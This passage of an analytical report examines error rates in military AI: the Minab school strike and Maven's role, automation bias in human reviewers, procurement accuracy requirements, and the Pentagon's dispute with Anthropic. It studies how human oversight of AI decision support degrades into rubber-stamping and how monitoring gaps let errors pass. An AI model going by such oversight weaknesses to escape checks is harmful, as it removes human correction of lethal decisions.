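- Staff used Maven to do in minutes the checking that had previously taken hours.

More seriously, CNN's sources also alleged that the platform on which staff prepared targets contained alerts that some intelligence was years out of date, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. If so, the commanders chose to accept a risk that the software had flagged.

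Better image recognition would not have corrected a record that was accurate when an analyst wrote it and later became outdated. Target lists become less reliable with age even if nobody makes a new mistake. If 0.5 percent of the sites on a list changed from military to civilian use each year, an invented but modest rate, about 5 percent would be wrong after ten years without a check. Withdrawing entries after a fixed time, the remedy for old nominations, would work here too, as long as commanders cannot waive the rule when they are in a hurry.

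Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security finds the strike hard to reconcile with that duty, because the compound was a fixed site and commercial satellite images showed its new use. It considers a war-crimes conviction unlikely without evidence that somebody knew the building was a school, and suggests dereliction of duty as a more realistic charge. But the UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

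### Did AI play a part in the strike?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, and blamed human error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, agreed, based on interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that software might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search would have turned up the school.

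AI has a larger role in later accounts. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though the same article calls AI's part in the strike unclear. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Bloomberg's sources also named overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

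These accounts can be reconciled. People created the false entry years before the war. Maven may then have shown it to officers quickly, in the same format as well-verified targets, and some officers may have assumed that the software had checked it. If so, AI made the error less likely to be found but did not cause it. The evidence for this is still second-hand. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that advisers to the defense secretary told staff the inquiry's report would not be published until after the elections on 3 November. The inquiry's report does not appear to have come out by early December.

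The military also passed up a chance to learn from the strike. After a notable attack, the DIA normally reviews all the relevant intelligence as the third stage of damage assessment. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered this review for Minab. An American official replied that the separate inquiry replaced it. But Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the inquiry's interviews with those involved, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not use what investigators had learned.

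Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir has added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. The Decoder describes a similar idea, an automatic comparison of target lists with public services such as Google Maps.

Militaries can tolerate many more mistakes from software that looks for reasons not to strike than from software that nominates targets. Suppose such a checker examines 1,000 targets, five of which are really schools or clinics. It catches four of the five and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other targets. Analysts spend about 50 hours on the 100 or so false alarms, at 30 minutes each, and prevent four strikes on schools or clinics. A nomination tool that was wrong about 10 percent of targets would be unacceptable without thorough checks. The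 checker would do harm only if officers took the absence of a flag as proof that a target was military, because it misses the fifth school or clinic.

### When there are only seconds to decide

Ships and air-defence batteries face the opposite problem, because they may die if they wait for more evidence. That is the main reason American policy exempts many defensive weapons from senior review. The record includes deadly mistakes of both kinds:

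| Incident | Mistake | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, Persian Gulf, 1987 | The crew did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft, which hit the ship with two missiles | 37 |
| USS Vincennes, Persian Gulf, 1988 | The crew took an airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down | 290 |
| Patriot battery, Saudi Arabia, 1991 | A software fault kept the battery from firing at an Iraqi Scud missile | 28 |
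| Patriot batteries, Iraq war, 2003 | The system took two allied aircraft for missiles | 3 |

The crew of the Vincennes knew what had happened to the Stark a year earlier. They were also fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, and they shot the airliner down about seven minutes later. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. An operator had also picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft still on the ground. With a better display, the captain might have seen the correct altitude.

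On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery's system misclassified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile, and the battery shot it down, killing its two crew. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust it.

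The same task force judged that Patriots had certainly destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles they engaged and probably the ninth. They also engaged the two aircraft, so two of 11 engagements were mistaken and precision was about 82 percent. Yet the false-alarm rate was tiny, because coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and the task force estimated that Patriots had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Real missiles were so rare that two false alarms among those millions of chances made up almost a fifth of the engagements.

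If an incoming missile would kill 30 soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill a crew of two, the threshold for firing would be a 2/32, or about 6 percent, chance that the target is a missile, so a precision of 82 percent would be ample. But that holds only if firing is the only way to reduce the danger. Against an enemy with few aircraft, a battery could turn off automatic fire against anything that might be a friendly plane and keep it for ballistic missiles. Working transponders and a radio link to headquarters also reduce mistaken shots without slowing the battery's response to a real missile.

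### Why holding fire can also kill

The 1991 Patriot failure shows that software can cause deaths by failing to engage a target. The battery at Dhahran had run for about 100 hours without a restart, and a small timing error had grown until the system looked for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. The battery never fired, and the missile hit a barracks. An evaluation that counted only unintended engagements would have recorded no error.

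Holding fire is also risky when an enemy is attacking. If analysts decline to strike a suspected rocket launcher because they are only 90 percent sure, it may fire at a town an hour later. Troops under fire may lose people while they wait for a second source. A force that gives up a precise strike may instead use artillery that endangers everyone nearby. A very strict standard for AI could therefore lead to more civilian deaths in some battles.

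These arguments are much weaker for a fixed site. A naval compound that has stood in the same place for decades will almost certainly be there the next day. Commanders may still want to hit it in the first wave, before its crews disperse, and delay would then put them at a disadvantage. But that disadvantage is usually small compared with the harm from striking a school, and checking a recent satellite picture takes minutes. For a launcher that is about to move, the same check could mean losing the only chance to strike, and for a missile 20 seconds from a ship there is no time to check.

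## Does human review make a higher error rate acceptable?

Armed forces usually rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes when there is time to check. MIL-STD-882E treats a human action as a barrier against a mishap, Britain rates risk on the assumption that safeguards work as intended, and the American weapons directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". None of the three sets a minimum share of errors that the person must catch.

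Let e be the share of a model's outputs that are wrong, and c the catch rate, the share of those errors that a reviewer stops. The errors that get through make up e × (1 − c) of all outputs. If e is 10 percent, uncaught errors make up 1 percent of all outputs when the reviewer catches 90 percent of the errors, and 7 percent when the reviewer catches 30 percent.

By the same formula, if a force will accept errors in 1 percent of outputs after review, the model's own error rate can be as high as 1 percent divided by (1 − c), where c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. That allows a model error rate of 10 percent if reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, but only about 1.4 percent if they catch 30 percent.

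Reviewers also reject correct outputs. In the table, three imaginary reviewers each check 1,000 target nominations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Share of errors caught | Share of correct nominations rejected | Wrong nominations approved | Correct nominations lost | Wrong share of the approved list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 5% | 10 | 45 | 1.2% |
| Hurried | 30% | 5% | 70 | 45 | 7.6% |
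| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 50 | 450 | 10% |

The random reviewer catches a larger share of errors than the hurried one but adds nothing, because the approved list is as unreliable as the original. A force could get the same result without review by striking half the targets, chosen at random. A catch rate therefore means little without the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects.

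### Experiments with cadets and the public

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that reviewers catch. It can lead them to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than human judgment. It makes reviewers discard more correct outputs.

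*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on both habits in a military setting. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft, and some pictures hid part of it. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

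Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. People who had done badly in practice rounds also switched more often than those who had done well.

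Switching could be the right choice, since half the advice was correct. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking a second opinion. The study is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of how much harm deference does.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the survey group, after adjusting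 for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The unadjusted figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The 8.3 percent figure does not mean that cadets caught the other 91.7 percent of errors, because the study does not count it as automation bias when a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch.

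The cadets' training may explain the difference in results, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77 percent correct in practice, against 52 percent for the public. Skill alone probably does not explain the difference in results, because it remained after adjustment for practice scores. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, and took the test three years after the public did.

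The study found no such difference in algorithm aversion, with rates of 44 percent for cadets and 45 percent for the public. These figures appear to count every round in which a participant kept their answer after receiving correct advice, even if that answer was already right, so they greatly overstate how often people refused good advice.

People deferred far more in two experiments by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants, 135 in the first and 423 in the second, saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which symbol one of the images had carried and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgement 58 percent of the time in the first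 experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first and from 65 to 41 percent in the second.

The cadets could look at the aircraft again, while participants in the drone game had only a fading memory to rely on. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable because they measure different things, but both studies suggest that people defer more when they have less evidence of their own.

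None of these experiments measured a catch rate that a commander could use. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Real target reviewers have more expertise and can consult other sources and colleagues, which should help them. But they may also be exhausted, under pressure to approve, and used to software that is nearly always right, whereas the advice in the experiments was wrong half the time. No armed force appears to have published the share of errors that its own reviewers catch.

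### Time, workload and what the screen shows

Haste makes reviewers miss things. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports an experiment in which people answered correctly 90.4 percent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high time pressure. Most of the extra mistakes were missed items rather than false alarms. If target reviewers react the same way, haste will mostly lead them to approve wrong nominations.

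Careful review takes a lot of staff. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in the first weeks of the war against Iran. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 170 hours a day, or more than 21 eight-hour shifts. Some Israeli officers said they spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender. At that pace, one person could approve the day's list in under two hours. A force that speeds up its targeting without adding reviewers is therefore likely to lower its catch rate, even if nobody changes the rules.

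A better display of an AI agent's work does not necessarily make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of showing people the steps an agent had taken. A new design that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. The extra confidence could do harm if it leads an officer to stop checking sooner.

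Claims about testing also affect reliance. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers called the adviser, human or AI, extensively tested. That is sensible if the claim is true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A vendor's exaggerated accuracy figure could mislead a real reviewer in the same way.

People may not notice how much they defer to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted a robot adviser's moral authority, and none reported following it blindly. This may show that people resist machines more on moral questions than on factual ones. But the study relies on participants' written accounts of their own behaviour, and people in other studies have realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

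### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People are bad at spotting things they seldom see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 percent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51 percent of the cancerous ones on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

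Adding reviewers did not solve the problem when the researchers took a majority vote. A group of seven students missed even more of the rare cells than a typical individual did, because most students were making the same mistake. Letting any single reviewer block an output can catch more errors. If two reviewers each catch 49 percent of errors independently, together they catch 74 percent. But they also reject more correct outputs, nearly 10 percent if each alone would reject 5 percent.

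Improving a model makes its errors rarer, which can make them harder to catch. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had 193 people choose between uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions. A software aid recommended one, and its information was reliable in either 65 or 90 percent of cases. Among people whose screen showed in detail how the aid had reached its scores, those with the less reliable aid rejected 76 percent of its wrong recommendations, while those with the more reliable aid rejected 65 percent.

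The evidence for the paradox is modest. The drop did not appear among people with a less detailed screen, and across the whole experiment the aid's reliability had no clear effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. Even where the drop appeared, a more reliable aid would usually be worth having. If an aid gave wrong advice 35 percent of the time and people caught 76 percent of it, 8.4 percent of decisions would be wrong. If an aid gave wrong advice 10 percent of the time and people caught 65 percent of it, 3.5 percent of decisions would be wrong.

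A larger drop in the reviewers' catch rate would reverse the result. Suppose a force replaces a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time with one that is wrong 2 percent of the time. If reviewers caught 90 percent of the old model's errors, 1 percent of its outputs were errors that got through. More errors get through with the new model if reviewers catch fewer than half of them. At a catch rate of 30 percent, the figure rises to 1.4 percent of outputs, even though the new model makes one-fifth as many errors.

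One way to help reviewers catch rare errors is to show them errors more often. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20 percent in the real work but raised it to 50 percent in the practice images, on which participants received feedback. Participants then missed fewer cancerous cells. Asking them for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

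A targeting staff could do something similar by planting known errors among the target nominations, as long as the software removed them before any order reached a weapon. This would also measure the reviewers' catch rate. If they caught all of 30 varied planted errors, the staff could be 95 percent confident, by the rule of thumb for trials with no failures, that they catch at least 90 percent of errors of those kinds.

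### What a reviewer can check

A mechanic has the best chance of catching the software's false alarms. If the software flags a failing bearing, the mechanic can remove and inspect it, which provides evidence independent of the forecast. Maintenance crews can therefore tolerate many false alarms as long as they have time for the inspections.

Human review of alerts can justify a higher false-alarm rate in logistics, but not a higher rate of missed failures. When the software misses a failing part, there is no alert to review, so crews can catch the error only if they also inspect parts the software hasn't flagged. In a helicopter rotor, missed failures are the errors that can kill people.

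Many flaws in a plan give no outward sign, much like bugs in a program that passes its tests, so a planner can miss them even after asking why the plan uses a certain bridge and comparing it with past operations. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise an AI agent that wrote computer code. Some of its programs contained defects that the available tests did not reveal. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them.

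Participants readily identified faulty programs when a failure was visible. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said a citation to a nonexistent article had reminded them to check more carefully, but the interviews didn't show whether such alertness lasts. Coding is only an analogy for planning, but a headquarters shouldn't assume that one bad plan will keep its staff alert for long.

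A target reviewer may see only the data that misled the model. Suppose that of 100 wrong target nominations, 40 come from misread images and 60 from an outdated database that the analyst also uses. An analyst who catches 36 of the 40 but none of the 60 catches only 36 percent of the errors overall. Giving the analyst a recent photograph or a public map could raise that share more than adding a second analyst with the same file.

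### When the person only approves

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, from the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) call the risk from autonomous weapons direct and the risk from decision support software indirect, because a person has to act on the software's mistake before it does harm.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support software also require different judgements from people. The user of an autonomous weapon has to assess an attack before switching the weapon on, and that assessment may be out of date by the time the weapon fires. An officer using decision-support software can judge later and with fresher information, but the software has filtered what the officer sees. The software can also influence more of the process, from the first list of targets to the damage report, whereas an autonomous weapon works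 only in the attack.

Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can turn the officer into a passive approver, so that decision support becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. Suppose an unsupervised weapon and nomination software each pick the wrong target 2 percent of the time. If a rushed officer catches 5 percent of the software's errors, then by the residual-error formula 1.9 percent of its nominations still lead to wrong attacks, compared with 2 percent of the weapon's attacks. American policy requires two senior reviews for many autonomous weapons but none for nomination software, which is hard to justify when the results are so close.

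A system's label doesn't reliably show which case applies. The Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode. An operator who has learned to trust the system may defer to it in either. Blanchard and Bruun suggest looking instead at the system's surroundings, at whether the software connects directly to a weapon, and at who may authorise its use and on what conditions. For decision support, they say, safeguards should focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. Measuring the share of wrong outputs that users catch would show whether they do so in practice.

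### A fair comparison with people

Defenders of military AI reply that people also make mistakes without it. In the Pentagon data on Maven, human analysts identified 84 percent of objects correctly, and participants in the drone game were right 72 and 65 percent of the time before receiving the robot's input. A process in which 7 percent of outputs are uncaught errors may therefore look good compared with an unaided staff, even though it falls short of perfection.

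The reply is fair, so a test should compare three groups: experienced staff alone, the software alone, and staff using the software. All three should have the same cases, information and time. The third group matters most because it represents how the software will be used in war, and it can do worse than people alone. In the luggage experiment, screeners were right 88.3 percent of the time without an automated aid and 86.3 percent with one. The test should also count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, since the more dangerous kind can increase even when the overall error rate does not.

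The human baseline can decline as staff rely on AI. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said their coding skills were getting rusty because AI now wrote everything. After two years of approving AI plans, a staff may plan less well than it did when testers measured it, and it may also have become worse at reviewing. Regular exercises without the software would show whether this has happened.

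If the software is much more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer's objections will usually be wrong. Suppose 99 percent of a model's target reports are correct, and an analyst who judges each object independently is right 84 percent of the time. When the analyst rejects a reported target, there is still about a 95 percent chance that it is real. An analyst with the final say would discard 158 real targets in every 1,000 reports to stop about eight false ones.

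Whether the objection should prevail depends on how much harm would come from wrongly attacking and from wrongly holding fire. In the earlier invented examples, a ship should fire at anything with more than about a 5 percent chance of being a missile, so one operator's doubt should not stop it. The land strike required 99 percent, and the analyst's doubt, though probably mistaken, lowers the chance below that, so the attack should wait until somebody finds better evidence.

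## How do buyers set and test accuracy requirements?

A tolerable error rate does not bind a supplier until a buyer writes it into a contract and testers can check it. To buy software that spots mines in drone pictures, for example, American officials would typically go through six steps:

1. Soldiers describe the task, such as finding mines ahead of an armoured column.
2. Officials turn the most important needs into key performance parameters. Each has a threshold, which here means the minimum acceptable performance, and often an objective, the level they would prefer.
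3. Testers collect a test set of pictures for which they know the right answers.
4. In developmental testing, engineers measure the software against the parameters.
5. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it under realistic conditions.
6. After fielding, somebody keeps measuring its errors, because the terrain, the enemy's mines and the software itself will change.

### Where contracts set numbers

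Buyers can set exact figures for equipment that clearly works or fails. A notice for parachutists' oxygen equipment, listed on the contracting site Govly, requires a reliability of 0.95 with 90 percent confidence. Testers can show this with 45 trials and no failures, or 77 trials and one failure.

Mine-detection software needs at least two limits, one for missed mines and one for false alarms, and the contract has to specify the terrain, weather and clutter in which they apply. Capping false alarms per square kilometre is safer than requiring a certain precision, because precision varies with how common mines are.

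Some requirements contain a number but no error rate. One minimum requirement in another Govly notice, for a vehicle-mounted counter-drone sensor, is to detect and track small drones at a range of at least 1,000 metres. A sensor that did this only half the time could arguably meet the requirement.

The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for their weekly deliverables. They added performance requirements to later contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test the products before committing to larger purchases.

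The public figures for Maven still cover speed more than accuracy. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, policy researchers Kane and Chaudhry (2026) note that intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. The latest public accuracy figures date from 2024.

### The Army's standard for finding mines

One published accuracy requirement is based on human performance. In April 2026 the US Army asked companies about software to find mines, improvised bombs and obstacles such as tank ditches while troops break through enemy defences. The software must detect at least as large a share of these hazards and obstacles as trained operators do, with no more false alarms, and greatly reduce the operators' workload, according to DefenseScoop's *Army eyeing automated target recognition tech to detect explosive hazards,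 battlefield obstacles* (2026).

Because the standard limits both missed detections and false alarms, a company cannot pass with software that flags every stone. The Army also wants the software to cope with clutter such as frisbees, tyres and vegetation. A test without clutter would greatly understate the false-alarm rate in a real field.

To put a number on a requirement that software match human operators, testers must measure the operators on the same ground and with the same sensors as the software. Proving a small difference also takes a large test. If operators find 90 percent of mines and the software finds 92 percent, testers would need about 1,300 mines to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the software is at least as good. That figure assumes they already know the operators' rate exactly.

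Software that matches human accuracy may not be good enough. If operators miss one mine in ten, software that misses as many would pass, and vehicles would still drive over the missed mines. The Army's notice was only a request for information, so the standard could change before a contract is signed. The Army planned to assess companies' algorithms in a laboratory in 2026.

Other notices name the accuracy measures but set no minimum scores. HigherGov's *3D Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Contested Environments* reproduces an Air Force call for software that recognises targets in three-dimensional radar images. Companies must report metrics such as the probability of detection and of correct identification, largely on synthetic data they generate themselves. This approach is reasonable for early research, when nobody knows what is achievable, but it would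 be a poor basis for buying a finished product.

Vendors' figures are hard to compare. In a request on the contracting site SamSearch, the Army asks companies for the detection and false-alarm rates they have achieved "on relevant datasets". Two companies could both report 95 percent after tests of very different difficulty. The National Interest's *The Bradley Fighting Vehicle Is Getting a Deadly Upgrade* reports that a general described target recognition with 98 percent accuracy. As with the launcher search, a buyer would need to know how many of the objects in the test were real targets before relying much on that figure.

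### Who chooses the test data

A supplier that has seen the test pictures can train its model on them, and the model will then score better in the test than in use. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI therefore requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, as the Navy engineering officer Courtney (2026) explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. But Kane and Chaudhry argue that in practice the Pentagon relies on benchmarks that vendors provide.

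The armed services also lack a common standard for what counts as enough evidence. According to Courtney, each service's testers set their own sample sizes, statistical methods and thresholds for acceptable risk. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force engine-failure forecasting model to ships' turbines, its testers would not have to read the Air Force's results. The Navy would need to do some new testing, since a turbine at sea fails differently from a jet engine, but a shared format for test results would let it see which errors the Air Force had already found.

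Testers often join a programme too late to influence the contract. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the policies governing most weapon programme spending largely failed to require testers' early involvement or repeated testing. A tester who arrives after the contract is signed may find that it sets requirements nobody can measure. The Pentagon agreed with most of GAO's 13 recommendations but does not expect to finish rewriting its policies until January 2028.

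Buyers also need contracts that cover testing after the purchase. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), a civilian body, bought planning software through an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to keep testing it, GAO reports. FEMA staff also found that a different model, which assesses disaster damage from images, had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training data. They did not document these limitations, so the next office to use the model may have to discover them itself.

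An armed force could do some of this checking in the field. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the Pentagon's first AI chief suggests training specialists who could test updated software in their own units. These specialists would notice local problems faster than a distant test centre, but they would also be under more pressure from commanders who want to use the software.

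### The audit of October 2026

*Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) on 14 October 2026, examines how some military AI projects handle requirements and monitoring. It covers the Pentagon's "responsible AI" programme, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum gave the programme six tenets, covering matters including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. The table combines results from NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

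| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do the project's requirements align with the responsible AI tenets? | Four reported that they did not |
| Will somebody continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three did not know |

The six projects with identified risks are not necessarily the worst. Every probabilistic system makes errors, so an office that has found no risks may not have looked hard enough, although some of the projects were at an early stage. The answers on monitoring are more worrying, because an error rate can rise from 2 to 10 percent without anyone noticing if nobody checks the outputs.

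None of these answers is an error rate, and a project could depart from the tenets and still have a strict accuracy requirement. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The sample is also too small to represent the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. Officials answered the survey between June and August 2025, so their answers don't reflect the effects of the AI strategy the Pentagon adopted in January 2026.

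The office that runs the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said they had run into problems during that gap which the council could have helped with. The Pentagon accepted the auditors' two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing problem, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

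Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that an Air Force respondent told the auditors that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data and algorithms. More staff would not solve this problem. Buyers can still test such a model from the outside, but testers who don't know what data it was trained on will find it harder to guess where it might fail.

### The 30-day target and the power to waive rules

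Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made speed a condition of buying AI. It requires the Department of War to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion". Hegseth also ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity", which he linked to truthful answers. Their stated purpose is to exclude models with ideological tuning. They might reward some kinds of accuracy, but they would not measure how often software misses a launcher.

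The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". On a plain reading, the board could waive the Pentagon's own manual on testing AI, including its rule about independent test data, but not a testing rule that Congress had put into law.

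Hegseth argues that delay also does harm. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The argument has some force. If an old model is wrong in 10 percent of outputs and a new one in 5 percent, a headquarters that produces 1,000 outputs a month will make 250 extra errors during a five-month delay. But the headquarters gains only if the new model is better at its particular task, which somebody has to test.

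Much of the present delay comes from certifying that software is secure enough to run on a military network, which has little to do with accuracy. Courtney puts the usual time at three to six months or longer. Kane and Chaudhry write that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and they say many barriers should have been removed long ago. They would let new models onto networks with provisional security approval. They would still fully enforce the separate check on whether a model does what its vendor claims, and they would keep a model out of targeting until its accuracy had been demonstrated against human analysts.

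### Fewer testers for more software

The Pentagon has had fewer people to carry out that check since May 2025, when Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, its independent testing office, by about half. In his order, he described some of the office's functions as redundant and not required by law. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, so a smaller central office does not end testing.

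Critics reply that the services then have more freedom to judge their own purchases. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. The responsible AI office began developing clearer testing processes in spring 2026, but then lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that no part of the Pentagon has enough capacity to test generative AI independently. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, but the auditors' staffing figures support part of the criticism.

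Supporters of faster purchasing also have reason to want more testers. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argued that forces can field systems faster only if they get test results faster. A shortage of testers can therefore slow deployment, unless officials deploy without the results.

Congress tried to fill part of the gap with its defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026, which required a team from across the Pentagon by June 2026 to develop performance standards and testing procedures for AI models. The team could have set common accuracy thresholds or a common method for choosing them. According to Kane and Chaudhry, by August the Pentagon had not set up the team and had also missed the deadlines for an AI testing environment and a governance committee.

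### The dispute with Anthropic

Suppliers can also set limits on how a force uses their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. In its January strategy, it had demanded models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications and ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts by early July. After the two sides failed to agree, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

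The Pentagon holds that the government, not a contractor, should decide which lawful uses are appropriate. A commander who has built a plan around a model also needs to know that the supplier will not restrict or change the model during an operation. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the Pentagon on testing, agree that leaving such policy decisions to private companies is problematic.

However, a company may know better than its customer where its product fails, and it has an interest in keeping the product out of those uses. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the sole judge of appropriate use. They also warn that the department now has an incentive to choose the vendors that impose the fewest limits, while it cannot verify what any of them deliver. The White House's Memorandum 11 reinforced this incentive by requiring agencies to end contracts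 with companies that restrict use.

The courts have disagreed so far. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for its speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November. Both cases were decided on free speech and security grounds, so they do not settle how accurate a model must be for any military use.

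Anthropic's limit on weapons was based on function, and it allowed some targeting tasks but not others. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Claude within Maven to generate and prioritise targets in the war against Iran, while The New York Times described a smaller role. On either account, the model could support decisions to attack as long as a person made them, so the protection the limit gave depended on how carefully that person checked the model's output.

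A contract could allow the government every lawful use of a system but have the supplier guarantee a level of accuracy only for the uses it had tested. The government would still make the final decision about how to use the system, and a commander who went beyond the tested uses would know that no one had guaranteed its accuracy. This would not resolve the disagreement over surveillance, where a perfectly accurate system might raise even greater objections.

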